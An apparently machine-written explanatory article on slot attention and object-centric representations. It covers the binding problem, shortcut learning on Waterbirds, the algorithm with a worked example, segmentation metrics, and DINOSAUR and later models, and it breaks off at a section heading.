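# Slot attention in visual reasoning and its robustness to spurious correlations

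## Objects, slots and shortcuts

Slot attention is a neural network component that turns an image into a small set of vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object in the scene. Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and it first succeeded on synthetic images of simple shapes. It was meant to help models with visual reasoning. For example, it should be easier to determine whether a red cube is left of a blue sphere from separate descriptions of each object than from one description of the whole image. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later proposed, in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, that breaking an image into its parts can also help against misleading regularities in training data, such as a bird's usual background. Both proposed benefits draw on older ideas about how networks represent images and how classifiers fail.

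### From pixels to patch vectors

An image encoder is a network that converts pixels into vectors. Most recent ones are vision transformers, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The encoder cuts an image of height $h$ and width $w$ into square patches of side $p$, which gives $hw/p^2$ patches. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches. The encoder maps the pixel values of each patch (768 numbers here) to a vector of fixed length and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. A stack of layers then updates every vector by mixing in information from all the others through self-attention. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of a bird's feathers may also carry information about the lake behind the bird.

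The full grid of output vectors, not grouped into objects, is called dense features. These are useful on their own. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a recent encoder, tests the last layer's patch vectors on segmentation, depth estimation and tracking without retraining the encoder for each task.

A classifier usually needs a single vector for the whole picture. One way to get it is to send an extra vector, the class token, through the layers with the patch vectors to gather information from all of them. Another is to average the patch vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the original vision transformer paper, found that the two methods work about equally well when each is trained with a suitable learning rate.

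### The binding problem

A single vector runs into trouble as soon as the picture holds two objects. Take a red cube and a blue sphere, and suppose that the summary is a plain sum of one vector per property:

$$u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}$$

If a network represents a scene by summing the feature vectors for its colours and shapes, a red cube beside a blue sphere gives the same sum as a blue cube beside a red sphere. The sum records both colours and both shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear. They treat it as one part of the binding problem, the difficulty networks have in flexibly combining pieces of information that belong together. A network could avoid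 the ambiguity by learning a separate feature for every combination of colour and shape, but it would then have no easy way to compare a red cube with a red sphere or detect that they share a colour.

Trained encoders are more complicated than a plain sum. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with captions. In one set of rendered scenes with two objects each, a sum of property vectors accounted for 71% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, and a sum of whole-object vectors for 84%. When the researchers subtracted the property part and trained a simple classifier on what was left, its accuracy at naming colours and shapes fell from 94% to 5%, but it still recognized the objects 85% of the time, so the image vectors do encode which properties belong to the same object.

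CLIP nevertheless behaves like a bag of properties when it matches a picture to a caption. Uselis and colleagues traced this to how it encodes combinations of properties. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of the objects' properties, then tested them on objects left out of training. Recognition of those objects from the predicted image vectors never exceeded 20%, which suggests that CLIP encodes each combination more or less separately, rather than by a general rule. This limit does not seem fundamental. The researchers also trained models from scratch on synthetic scenes drawn from 125,000 possible objects. Those models' recognition of unseen objects rose from below chance to near-perfect when the training data included 40% of the objects instead of 30%.

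How much of the pairing does a summary vector lose? Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put a number on it. Let $O$ be the list of which colour-and-shape combinations a scene contains, and $Z$ the encoder's output. Binding information is then

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

the number of bits of uncertainty about $O$ that disappear once $Z$ is known. Their images each showed 18 of 64 possible combinations, without overlap, which left 39.9 bits to resolve. They trained probes, small networks that try to read the combinations out of a representation, on DINOv2-Large, an encoder that learned from images without labels. The best probe on the class token recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%. A probe that could attend to the full set of patch vectors recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%.

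If the dense features already contain nearly all the pairings, a slot model built on such an encoder can add little missing information, at least in scenes this clean, and can only arrange the information better. That might still help a good deal, because a probe shows only that information can be extracted, and Huang and colleagues note that a model may contain information that its later stages never use.

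### Slots as a remedy

Greff and colleagues proposed that a description of objects should have three properties, the first of which is separation. The features of one object must not interfere with those of another, and they must act as a unit, so that when an object disappears from the scene, all its features do too. Separation also has to work for combinations the network has never encountered, so it cannot depend on a learned category for each kind of object.

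Object descriptions must also share a common format, meaning the same layout for every object, so that a network can learn a relation such as "bigger than" once and apply it to any pair of objects. What it learns about grasping one cup should likewise transfer to another.

Disentanglement here means that separate parts of the vector describing an object should encode separate attributes, such as colour and shape, so that changing the colour leaves the part for shape unchanged. This makes individual attributes easy to read from the vector and helps the model handle new combinations of familiar ones.

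The simplest way to achieve separation that they describe is to give each object its own slot. A slot is one of a small set of vectors, all in the same format, each meant to describe one object or region of an image. A description of a scene as a set of such vectors is called an object-centric representation. Two slots remove the ambiguity between the cube and the sphere, because one vector represents red and cube, the other represents blue and sphere, and swapping the colours changes both. Using the same network weights for every slot gives the slots their common format. Another model, the reader, takes the slots as input and produces the class or the answer.

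A grid of patch vectors already has some of these advantages, and Greff and colleagues count such grids as a kind of slot. But each patch vector is tied to a fixed location, so when an object moves, different vectors describe it, and a large object is spread over many vectors. Slots that aren't tied to a location avoid this, but they are interchangeable, so something has to keep them from all describing the same object. Slot attention does this by making the slots compete for parts of the image.

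The slot attention architecture does not guarantee disentanglement, because a slot can describe only one object and still mix colour and shape across all its entries.

### Waterbirds and the vocabulary of shortcuts

Shortcut learning differs from the binding problem, in which a representation may lose or scramble information. In shortcut learning, the right information is available but the classifier relies on something else. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made to illustrate this failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water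 and 95% of the landbirds on land.

Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, of very unequal size:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

*ExMap* (2024) and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) give the same training counts, which add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report. For the test set, *ExMap* gives 2,255 landbirds on each background, while the 2023 paper gives 2,225. Only 2,255 fits the total of 5,794 test images, so 2,225 looks like a misprint.

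The link between scenery and class in Waterbirds is a spurious correlation because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where the model will be used. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats spuriousness as dependent on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the scenery would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Some spurious correlations come from the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture bears the same photographer's signature.

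A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation in the training data. Not every model trained on such data learns the shortcut, but many do, because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. For example, if most of the crows in the training images are in forests and most of the gulls are not, detecting forest is often easier to learn than telling the birds apart.

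The related word "confounder" has two meanings. In the study of causes, it is a common cause of two things; the survey's example is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. Many machine learning papers use the word for the irrelevant cue itself, here the background. "Confounded data" follows this second usage and means training data in which an irrelevant property varies with the label, either partly or without exception. *AIM* (2025) explains that Waterbirds exists in both forms, the usual 95% version and a 100% version whose training set has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The 95% version has 240 training images that contradict the background rule, while the 100% version has none, so its labels alone do not favor a model that uses the bird over one that uses the background.

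Average accuracy can hide all this. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the usual training set correctly (95.0%), but it would get every image wrong in two of the four groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, in which case the score stays high until deployment.

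Researchers therefore use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and irrelevant property where the model does worst. For the imaginary classifier, it is zero. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training set, so the average still describes performance on data like the training data.

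Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all training images, produces a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Arefin and colleagues list 97.3% average accuracy and 62.6% worst-group accuracy, figures they took from earlier papers. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four, misclassifying 37.4% of it lowers the weighted average by less than half a percentage point.

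The 62.6% depends on how the model was trained, though. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from the same architecture with default settings, and 6.7% when they stopped training early, even though average accuracy was still 93.8%. *ExMap* reports 76.8% for ordinary training. The choice of encoder matters at least as much. *A^2* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies from 72.7% with the smallest DINOv2 encoder to 92.8% with the largest, using the whole image without dividing it into objects. A gain credited to slots therefore means little unless the comparison model has the same encoder and comparable training.

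A slot model given one of these pictures would ideally put the mallard in one vector and the lake in another. This separation does not by itself stop a classifier from using the wrong cue. The classifier can still use the lake's vector, and some misleading cues, such as an object's colour, belong to the object itself.

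## How slot attention divides an image into slots

Slot attention sorts patch vectors into groups and summarizes each group in one vector, called a slot. The slots start as random vectors. The algorithm then alternates between dividing each patch among the slots according to how well each slot matches it and recomputing each slot from its share of the patches. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn et al., 2020) gives the algorithm in about ten lines of pseudocode, none of which refers to objects. The groups correspond to objects only if training encourages it, and much of the later progress has come from changing the training rather than the algorithm.

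### The algorithm, step by step

The input is a set of $N$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, one for each position in the encoder's output grid. Locatello and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network as the encoder. Most later models use the patch vectors of a vision transformer.

Slot attention treats these vectors as an unordered set, so it cannot use a vector's position in the image unless the vector itself encodes it. The 2020 model therefore adds a position embedding to each vector, which encodes the vector's distances to the four edges of the grid. Without the embedding, the model could still learn to predict colours and shapes, but it was worse at locating and separating objects.

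Next, the model draws $K$ starting slots, each independently from the same Gaussian distribution:

$$s_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2)), \qquad j = 1,\dots,K$$

All slots share the same learned $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so no slot starts out assigned to spheres or to the top left corner, and a user can run the trained model with more slots than it had in training. Locatello and colleagues also tried learning a separate Gaussian for each slot. This slightly improved results when the model learned from labels but worsened them when it learned from images alone. It also prevented users from adding slots after training.

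Then the loop begins. Three learned linear maps turn each slot into a query $q(s_j)$ and each patch into a key $k(x_i)$ and a value $v(x_i)$, all of length $D$ (64 in the original). Queries and keys determine which slots receive a patch, and the values are what the slots receive. The match between patch $i$ and slot $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}},$$

and a softmax over the slots turns the matches for one patch into shares:

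$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The slots compete for each patch because their shares of it add up to one, so a slot can gain a larger share only if other slots lose some of theirs. Ordinary attention takes the softmax over the inputs instead. Each slot would then spread its attention over the patches without regard to the other slots, and two slots could attend to the same cube while none attended to the sphere. When Locatello and colleagues took the softmax over the inputs in slot attention, performance fell significantly on both tasks they tested.

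Each slot now collects the values of its patches in a weighted mean:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}}$$

A tiny constant added to the shares prevents division by zero. The division keeps a slot that covers a large region from getting a much longer vector than a slot that covers a small one. Using a plain sum instead made training less stable and lowered scores.

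In the last step, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines $u_j$ with the old slot to produce the new one. A GRU is a small network that learns how much of an old vector to keep and how much to replace. A second small network can then add a correction. The same two networks update each slot separately. Layer normalization rescales a vector's entries to a standard range, which mainly speeds up training. The model normalizes the patches before the loop and the slots at the start of each round.

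The original model runs this loop three times. In the paper's ablations (tests that remove or change one component at a time), a single round was clearly worse, and training with more than three slowed learning. After training, though, extra rounds generally improved the result, especially in crowded scenes. The module's computation grows in proportion to $T \cdot D \cdot N \cdot K$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so doubling the number of patches only doubles the computation.

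### One round by hand

Suppose two numbers describe each patch, roughly its redness and blueness. Two patches show a red cube, one shows a blue sphere, and one shows a grey floor. The random starting slots are $s_1 = (1, 0.5)$ and $s_2 = (0.5, 1)$. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the three linear maps leave vectors unchanged, omits layer normalization, and uses the weighted mean itself as the new slot.

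With $D = 2$, every dot product gets divided by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The first patch, $(4, 0)$, has a dot product of 4 with slot 1 and 2 with slot 2, so its matches are 2.828 and 1.414. Slot 1's share is $e^{2.828}/(e^{2.828}+e^{1.414}) \approx 0.804$. The other patches work the same way:

| Patch | Vector | Match with slot 1 | Match with slot 2 | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
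| Cube, left part | (4, 0) | 2.828 | 1.414 | 0.804 | 0.196 |
| Cube, right part | (3, 0) | 2.121 | 1.061 | 0.743 | 0.257 |
| Sphere | (0, 4) | 1.414 | 2.828 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Floor | (1, 1) | 1.061 | 1.061 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | | | | 2.243 | 1.757 |

Each row of shares adds up to one, but the columns do not, which is why the weighted mean divides by the column total. Slot 1 becomes

$$\frac{0.804\,(4,0) + 0.743\,(3,0) + 0.196\,(0,4) + 0.500\,(1,1)}{2.243} \approx (2.7,\ 0.6),$$

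and slot 2 becomes about $(1.2, 2.1)$. A small initial lean towards red or blue has grown into a large one. In the second round, slot 1 takes 0.99 and 0.96 of the two cube patches and only 0.01 of the sphere.

The floor, by contrast, matches both slots about equally, so slot 1's share of it is 0.49 in the second round and 0.48 in the third. The weighted mean for the cube's slot therefore mixes the cube with about half of the floor. The full-size model similarly tended to spread plain backgrounds across its slots.

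### A learned version of k-means

The alternation between assigning and averaging is much older than slot attention. K-means, a standard clustering method, assigns each data point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Soft k-means lets a point belong partly to several centres. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, set the two methods side by side. In soft k-means the shares are

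$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\beta \lVert s_j - x_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\beta \lVert s_l - x_i\rVert^2}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply points prefer the nearest centre, and each centre then moves to the weighted mean of the points, just as a slot does.

The stripped-down version in the worked example differs from this only in its use of a dot product where soft k-means uses a squared distance. Expanding the square shows how much that matters:

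$$-\lVert s_j - x_i\rVert^2 = 2\, s_j\cdot x_i - \lVert s_j\rVert^2 - \lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every slot, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a dot product minus a penalty for long slot vectors. If all slots have the same length, the two rules give identical shares for a suitable $\beta$. Otherwise, the dot product favours long slots that point in roughly the right direction.

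The full module also has learned parts that k-means lacks. The linear maps determine which differences between patches count, and the GRU and the network after it determine how a slot changes. Depending on its training, the module can therefore group patches by colour, location or object. Locatello and colleagues list as a limitation that only the training task pushes the module towards objects rather than colours or regions.

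### Why slots are interchangeable

Slot attention has two symmetries, which Locatello and colleagues state as one equation. Let $X$ hold the patch vectors and $S$ the starting slots, and let $\pi_i$ and $\pi_s$ be any reorderings of the two. Then

$$\operatorname{SlotAttention}(\pi_i X,\ \pi_s S) = \pi_s \operatorname{SlotAttention}(X, S)$$

Shuffling the patches doesn't change the final slots (permutation invariance), and shuffling the starting slots only shuffles the final slots in the same way (permutation equivariance). Both properties hold because patches affect the slots only through sums, which don't depend on order, and every slot goes through the same networks. The softmax mixes slots together, but only through a sum over all of them.

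Permutation equivariance reflects the common format that Greff and colleagues asked for, and it also explains why the starting slots have to be random. If two slots started with identical values, swapping them would leave the starting set unchanged. By the equation, swapping them would then leave the final set unchanged too, so the two slots would still be identical after any number of rounds.

Slot 3 may hold the bird in one image and the lake in the next. Its contents can even change when the model processes the same image twice from different random starts. A classifier that uses the slots therefore can't select or ignore a slot by its number and has to recognize the relevant slot by its contents.

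### Learning by reconstruction

Most slot models learn without labels, as autoencoders: the slots must contain enough information for a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the image. In the 2020 design the decoder handles one slot at a time. It copies the slot vector to every cell of a small grid, adds position embeddings so that the cells differ, and expands the grid into a full-size picture with convolutional layers. For slot $j$, this gives a colour image $\hat{x}_j$ and a map $\alpha_j$ of how strongly the slot claims each pixel. A softmax over the slots turns these maps into masks, which weight the colour images in the final reconstruction:

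$$m_j = \frac{e^{\alpha_j}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_l}}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \odot \hat{x}_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The masks sum to one at every pixel, so the slots compete a second time, now over how much each contributes to that pixel in the reconstruction. Because the decoder processes each slot separately, it can't use details from one slot to draw another slot's region.

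*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, by Papa, Winther and Dittadi, suggests that the small size of a slot is at best part of the reason slot attention favours objects. A small slot could favour objects because one whole object is easier to describe in 64 numbers than fragments of several. But when Papa and colleagues varied the slot size on scenes with textured objects, they found no significant change in how well the model separated the objects. The design of the encoder and decoder mattered more.

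A trained model of this kind produces two sets of masks, the attention shares $a_{ij}$ and the decoder's masks $m_j$. The two sets may not match, and papers differ in which one they evaluate.

### Two ways to score a segmentation

Researchers usually judge slots by comparing their masks with masks that people drew or that the rendering software supplied. The older score starts from the Rand index (RI), the fraction of pixel pairs on which two segmentations agree, either because both put the two pixels together or because both keep them apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement by chance:

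$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]$ is the expected RI of random groupings with the same group sizes. Random masks score about 0 and perfect masks score 1, or 100 in papers that use percentages. FG-ARI, the foreground version, counts only the pixels that belong to true objects.

Mean best overlap (mBO) does include the background. For each true mask $G_g$, it finds the predicted mask $P_j$ with the highest overlap, measured as the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together, and then averages over the $n$ true masks:

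$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n} \max_j \frac{|G_g \cap P_j|}{|G_g \cup P_j|}$$

The instance version treats each object separately, while the class version first merges all objects of the same class, so three dogs share one ground-truth mask.

Suppose a cube covers 100 pixels and its slot covers the cube plus 100 pixels of floor. The extra floor doesn't affect FG-ARI, but it lowers the cube's overlap score to 0.5. A high FG-ARI is therefore weak evidence that slots separate a bird from the lake behind it.

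FG-ARI can also be high when a model fails to separate objects. Joy and colleagues built a variant of slot attention that adds up patches instead of averaging them, and all but a few of its slots tended to become inactive. When they scored the grouping module's own masks on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, this variant had the highest FG-ARI of the six methods they compared (49.9, against 18.6 for slot attention). However, its instance mBO was only 19.2, against 38.3 for slot attention. Its FG-ARI was probably high because many PASCAL VOC images contain a single large object, which a model that groups everything together never splits. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) omits FG-ARI from its comparisons because the metric doesn't account for the background or the accuracy of boundaries.

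### The results of 2020

Locatello and colleagues tested the unsupervised model on three synthetic datasets. CLEVR6 consists of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Multi-dSprites of flat shapes that may overlap, and Tetrominoes of three Tetris-like pieces per image. They compared it with two earlier models, IODINE and MONet, and with a "slot MLP" that replaces slot attention with an ordinary network whose outputs have a fixed order. These are FG-ARI scores, in percent:

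| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The Tetrominoes figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the model cut the images into stripes. On CLEVR6, slot attention was no more accurate than IODINE but trained faster, taking about 24 hours instead of seven days on eight graphics processors. After training on scenes of at most six objects, the model performed well on scenes of up to ten when it had 11 slots instead of seven.

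Locatello and colleagues tested the learned parts by replacing the linear maps, the GRU and the normalization with operations that do nothing, which leaves roughly the algorithm of the worked example. The CLEVR6 score dropped from 98.8 to 75.5.

Slot attention did not need colour to separate objects, although separating them by shape alone was clearly harder. Objects in these datasets mostly have one colour each, so a model might simply group pixels by colour. To check this, the researchers trained a model on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, and it still scored 98.5. Greyscale images retain shading and brightness, however. In a harder test with white shapes on a black background, where only outlines separate the objects, the model scored 69.4, slightly ahead of IODINE's 64.8.

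The model typically spread the uniform background across all slots, much as happened with the floor in the worked example. When the researchers trained five models with 11 slots on CLEVR6, only one learned to put the background in a separate slot. Locatello and colleagues considered this spreading a harmless by-product of the attention mechanism, and it was harmless for separating objects on a plain grey floor. It could not have shown up in the FG-ARI scores. If the background were correlated with the label, the same behaviour would put the misleading cue into every slot, including the bird's.

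### Learning from labels

The same module can also learn from a list of the objects in each image, with their positions, colours, shapes, materials and sizes. A small network, shared by all slots, predicts one object's properties from each slot. Neither the slots nor the list has a meaningful order, so predictions can't be matched to objects by their order. With $K$ objects there are $K!$ ways to pair them with predictions, or 3,628,800 for ten objects.

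Training therefore uses the cheapest pairing:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell\big(y_{\pi(j)},\ f(s_j)\big)$$

Here $f(s_j)$ is the prediction from slot $j$, $\pi$ is a pairing of slots with objects, $y_{\pi(j)}$ is the object paired with slot $j$, and $\ell$ measures the error. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all of them. If an image has fewer objects than slots, empty entries fill the rest of the object list, and the network also predicts whether each slot holds an object.

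On CLEVR scenes with three to ten objects, slot attention reached an average precision of 94.3% when predictions had to match all four of an object's categorical properties but not its position. The best earlier method reached 85.2%. Average precision reflects both how many predictions are correct and how many objects the model finds. When predictions also had to fall within 0.5 units of the true position, on axes running from −3 to 3, slot attention's average precision fell to 56.0%. With a limit of 0.25 units, it fell to 10.8%.

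The labels contain no masks, yet this model's attention shares scored an ARI of 78.0 when treated as a segmentation. Attending to one object per slot is evidently a good way to fill in such a list.

### Why pixel reconstruction failed on photographs

Locatello and colleagues correctly expected slot attention to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds. Papa and colleagues isolated the effect of texture by giving the objects in CLEVR and Multi-dSprites elaborate surfaces and leaving the backgrounds plain. They made the surfaces with neural style transfer, which repaints an image in the style of another. On these images, MONet grouped pixels by colour, so one slot held similarly coloured fragments of several objects. Slot attention did better. It blurred the textures away and relied more on shape, though it still split some objects across several slots. Larger encoders and decoders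 improved its masks and reconstructions.

Across the models tested, those with good masks also tended to have slots from which a simple network could read the objects' properties. Reconstruction error, which training minimizes, was a much less reliable indicator of slot quality. MONet's standard version, for example, reconstructed images better than slot attention did but had worse slots.

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested the pixel-trained model on more realistic images from MOVi-C and MOVi-E. These synthetic datasets place scanned everyday objects in front of detailed backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects per image in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The model did no better than a grid of regular blocks drawn without using the image. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) uses the term "slot collapse"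 for this outcome, in which slots attach to compact blocks of positions instead of objects.

Seitzer and colleagues suspected that the training signal was at fault. A model can quickly reduce its pixel error by matching the average colour of each region, and a rectangular region works about as well for this as one shaped like a dog. Matching colours is nearly the same as finding objects when every object has a single colour, but not in a photograph of a spotted dog on patterned carpet, where the dog and the carpet each have several colours.

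### DINOSAUR: reconstructing features instead

Their remedy was to keep slot attention and change what the decoder has to rebuild. DINO is a method for training encoders on images without labels, and the vectors it produces for different parts of one object tend to resemble each other even when the pixels do not. DINOSAUR, the model of Seitzer and colleagues, passes an image through a frozen DINO vision transformer to get patch vectors $h$, groups these into slots, and trains the slots to reproduce $h$:

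$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \operatorname{Decoder}(s_1,\dots,s_K) - h \rVert^2$$

This method, feature reconstruction, leaves the grouping module almost unchanged. The module needs no extra position embeddings because the transformer's vectors already contain enough information about location. A small network transforms each patch vector before the loop.

The change introduced both a strong pretrained encoder and a new target, so Seitzer and colleagues tested them separately. When they kept the DINO encoder but used pixels as the target, the slots formed stripes, whether the encoder was frozen or continued to learn. When they used DINO features as the target with a convolutional encoder that had not been pretrained, the model found objects about as well as the full version, so the improvement came from the target. Target features from three other self-supervised training methods worked about as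 well as DINO's.

The following table gives the results on the MOVi datasets. K-means refers here to ordinary clustering of each image's DINO vectors, without slots or further training.

| Method | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| Slot attention, pixel target | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| K-means on DINO vectors | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
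| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

Blocks also score in the forties, so a score in that range is not impressive. On MOVi-C, plain k-means clustering nearly equals DINOSAUR's mBO, so the pretrained features account for much of the overlap with objects. Slots add more on the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, and they separate objects much better than k-means does on both datasets.

DINOSAUR can use either of two decoders. The simpler one follows the 2020 recipe, with one pass per slot and masks that sum to one, but it outputs a feature vector for each patch instead of colours for each pixel. The other is a transformer that predicts the patch vectors one after another, using all slots and the patches predicted so far. It reconstructs features with roughly half the error of the simpler decoder. On MOVi-C it raises mBO from 35.0 to 42.4 because its masks are tighter, but lowers FG-ARI from 66.0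 to 55.7 because it splits objects across spare slots. On photographs it also tends to put several objects of the same kind into one slot. Both versions form slots with the same algorithm, but the choice of decoder affects which parts of an image are grouped as one object.

### What has changed by 2026

Work on photographs has largely dropped the convolutional encoder and the pixel target. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which slot attention runs on the patch vectors of a frozen, pretrained vision transformer and a decoder reconstructs those vectors. SPOT, a widely used model of this type, trains a second copy of itself to match the attention masks of the first and varies the order in which a transformer decoder predicts the patches. MUFASA runs a separate slot attention module on each of the encoder's last four layers and merges the results.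 In the paper's comparison, instance mBO on PASCAL VOC is 24.6 for the original slot attention, 44.0 for DINOSAUR and 51.3 for SPOT with MUFASA. These scores don't establish whether each slot holds one object and nothing else.

Other groups use diffusion decoders. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a corrupted image, and in these systems the slots guide the removal. Most build on Stable Diffusion, a large image generator trained on captioned pictures, so they benefit from text supervision that DINOSAUR does not use. *Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) avoids this supervision by training a diffusion decoder from scratch to denoise DINO features. Diffusion decoders are attractive mainly for generating and editing images. Bock and colleagues judge most such models worse than feature reconstruction at finding objects.

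*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) presents SlotAdapt, a diffusion design in which an additional vector captures the background and overall style, which reduces the need for the slots to do so. The 2020 slot attention module gave the background no special treatment.

The number of slots is another weak point, since users of most models must fix it in advance. With too few slots, objects merge, and with too many, they break into parts. Ouyang and colleagues start with up to 33 slots for COCO, a set of cluttered everyday photographs, and rate each slot by the proportion of its attention that falls on patches where it has the largest share:

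$$Q_j = \frac{\sum_{i \,:\, j \text{ wins } i} a_{ij}}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

In the second round of the worked example, slot 1 would be rated about 0.8, because a fifth of its attention lies on a floor patch that slot 2 narrowly wins. During training, the decoder relies mainly on a set of highly rated slots that together cover most of the image. After training, all slots compete, and those that win no patches drop out.

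Researchers still use the core of the algorithm, although they have begun to question its parts. Joy and colleagues removed every learned component from the grouping module, as Locatello and colleagues had done in 2020, but gave it frozen DINO features. On PASCAL VOC, instance mBO for the attention masks fell only from 38.3 to 37.4. In 2020 the same simplification had lowered FG-ARI by 23 points on much easier images. The two drops aren't directly comparable because the scores and datasets differ, but the drop on PASCAL VOC was probably small because pretrained features already place patches of the same object close together, which leaves less for the module to learn.

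*Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with the weighted mean. When an object in a video disappears behind another, its slot may receive only 5% of each patch's attention. Dividing these shares by their small total scales them up to full strength, so the slot fills with content from other objects. The paper's method multiplies each resulting weight by the square root of the original share, so a slot with weak matches receives a weak update.

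Researchers still use the original module for synthetic puzzles. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies it with position embeddings and a softmax over slots, much as in 2020. It then filters and sorts the slots and converts them into binary codes for a network of logic operations.

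## What slots add to visual reasoning

Slots could make a model's answers about a scene more accurate, reduce the data or computation it needs, and let people check which object an answer depended on. The evidence is most consistent for reduced data or computation needs. Accuracy improves mainly when the model that uses the slots is small or its training data lack variety, and large models often do as well or better with dense features. Slots make answers easier to inspect, but a recent check suggests that correct answers often don't depend mainly on the slots for the relevant objects.

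### How a reader uses slots

A reader can't rely on the order of the slots, which varies from image to image. One solution is to apply the same small network to every pair of slots and add up the results, as a relation network does:

$$\text{answer} = g\Big(\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f(s_i, s_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $q$ is a vector for the question, $f$ compares two slots given the question, and $g$ turns the sum into an answer. Reordering the slots only reorders the terms of the sum, so the answer stays the same. Seven slots give 49 ordered pairs, while 256 patch vectors give 65,536.

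Recent comparisons mostly use a transformer instead. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024), a pretrained language model first converts the question into a sequence of vectors. Linear layers bring the question vectors and the slots to the same length, and a two-number tag marks each as text or image. Only the question vectors get position codes, because word order matters. A learned class token joins the sequence, and attention layers mix information among all the vectors. A small network then maps the class token to a probability for each possible answer.

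Suppose the question is what shape lies to the right of a green cube. Attention could match the words "green cube" to one slot, compare the location encoded in that slot with those in the others to find the object on the right, and pass that object's shape to the class token. The same reasoning model can take dense features, a longer sequence of image vectors, so researchers can compare the two inputs directly.

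### Early readers and the relational bottleneck

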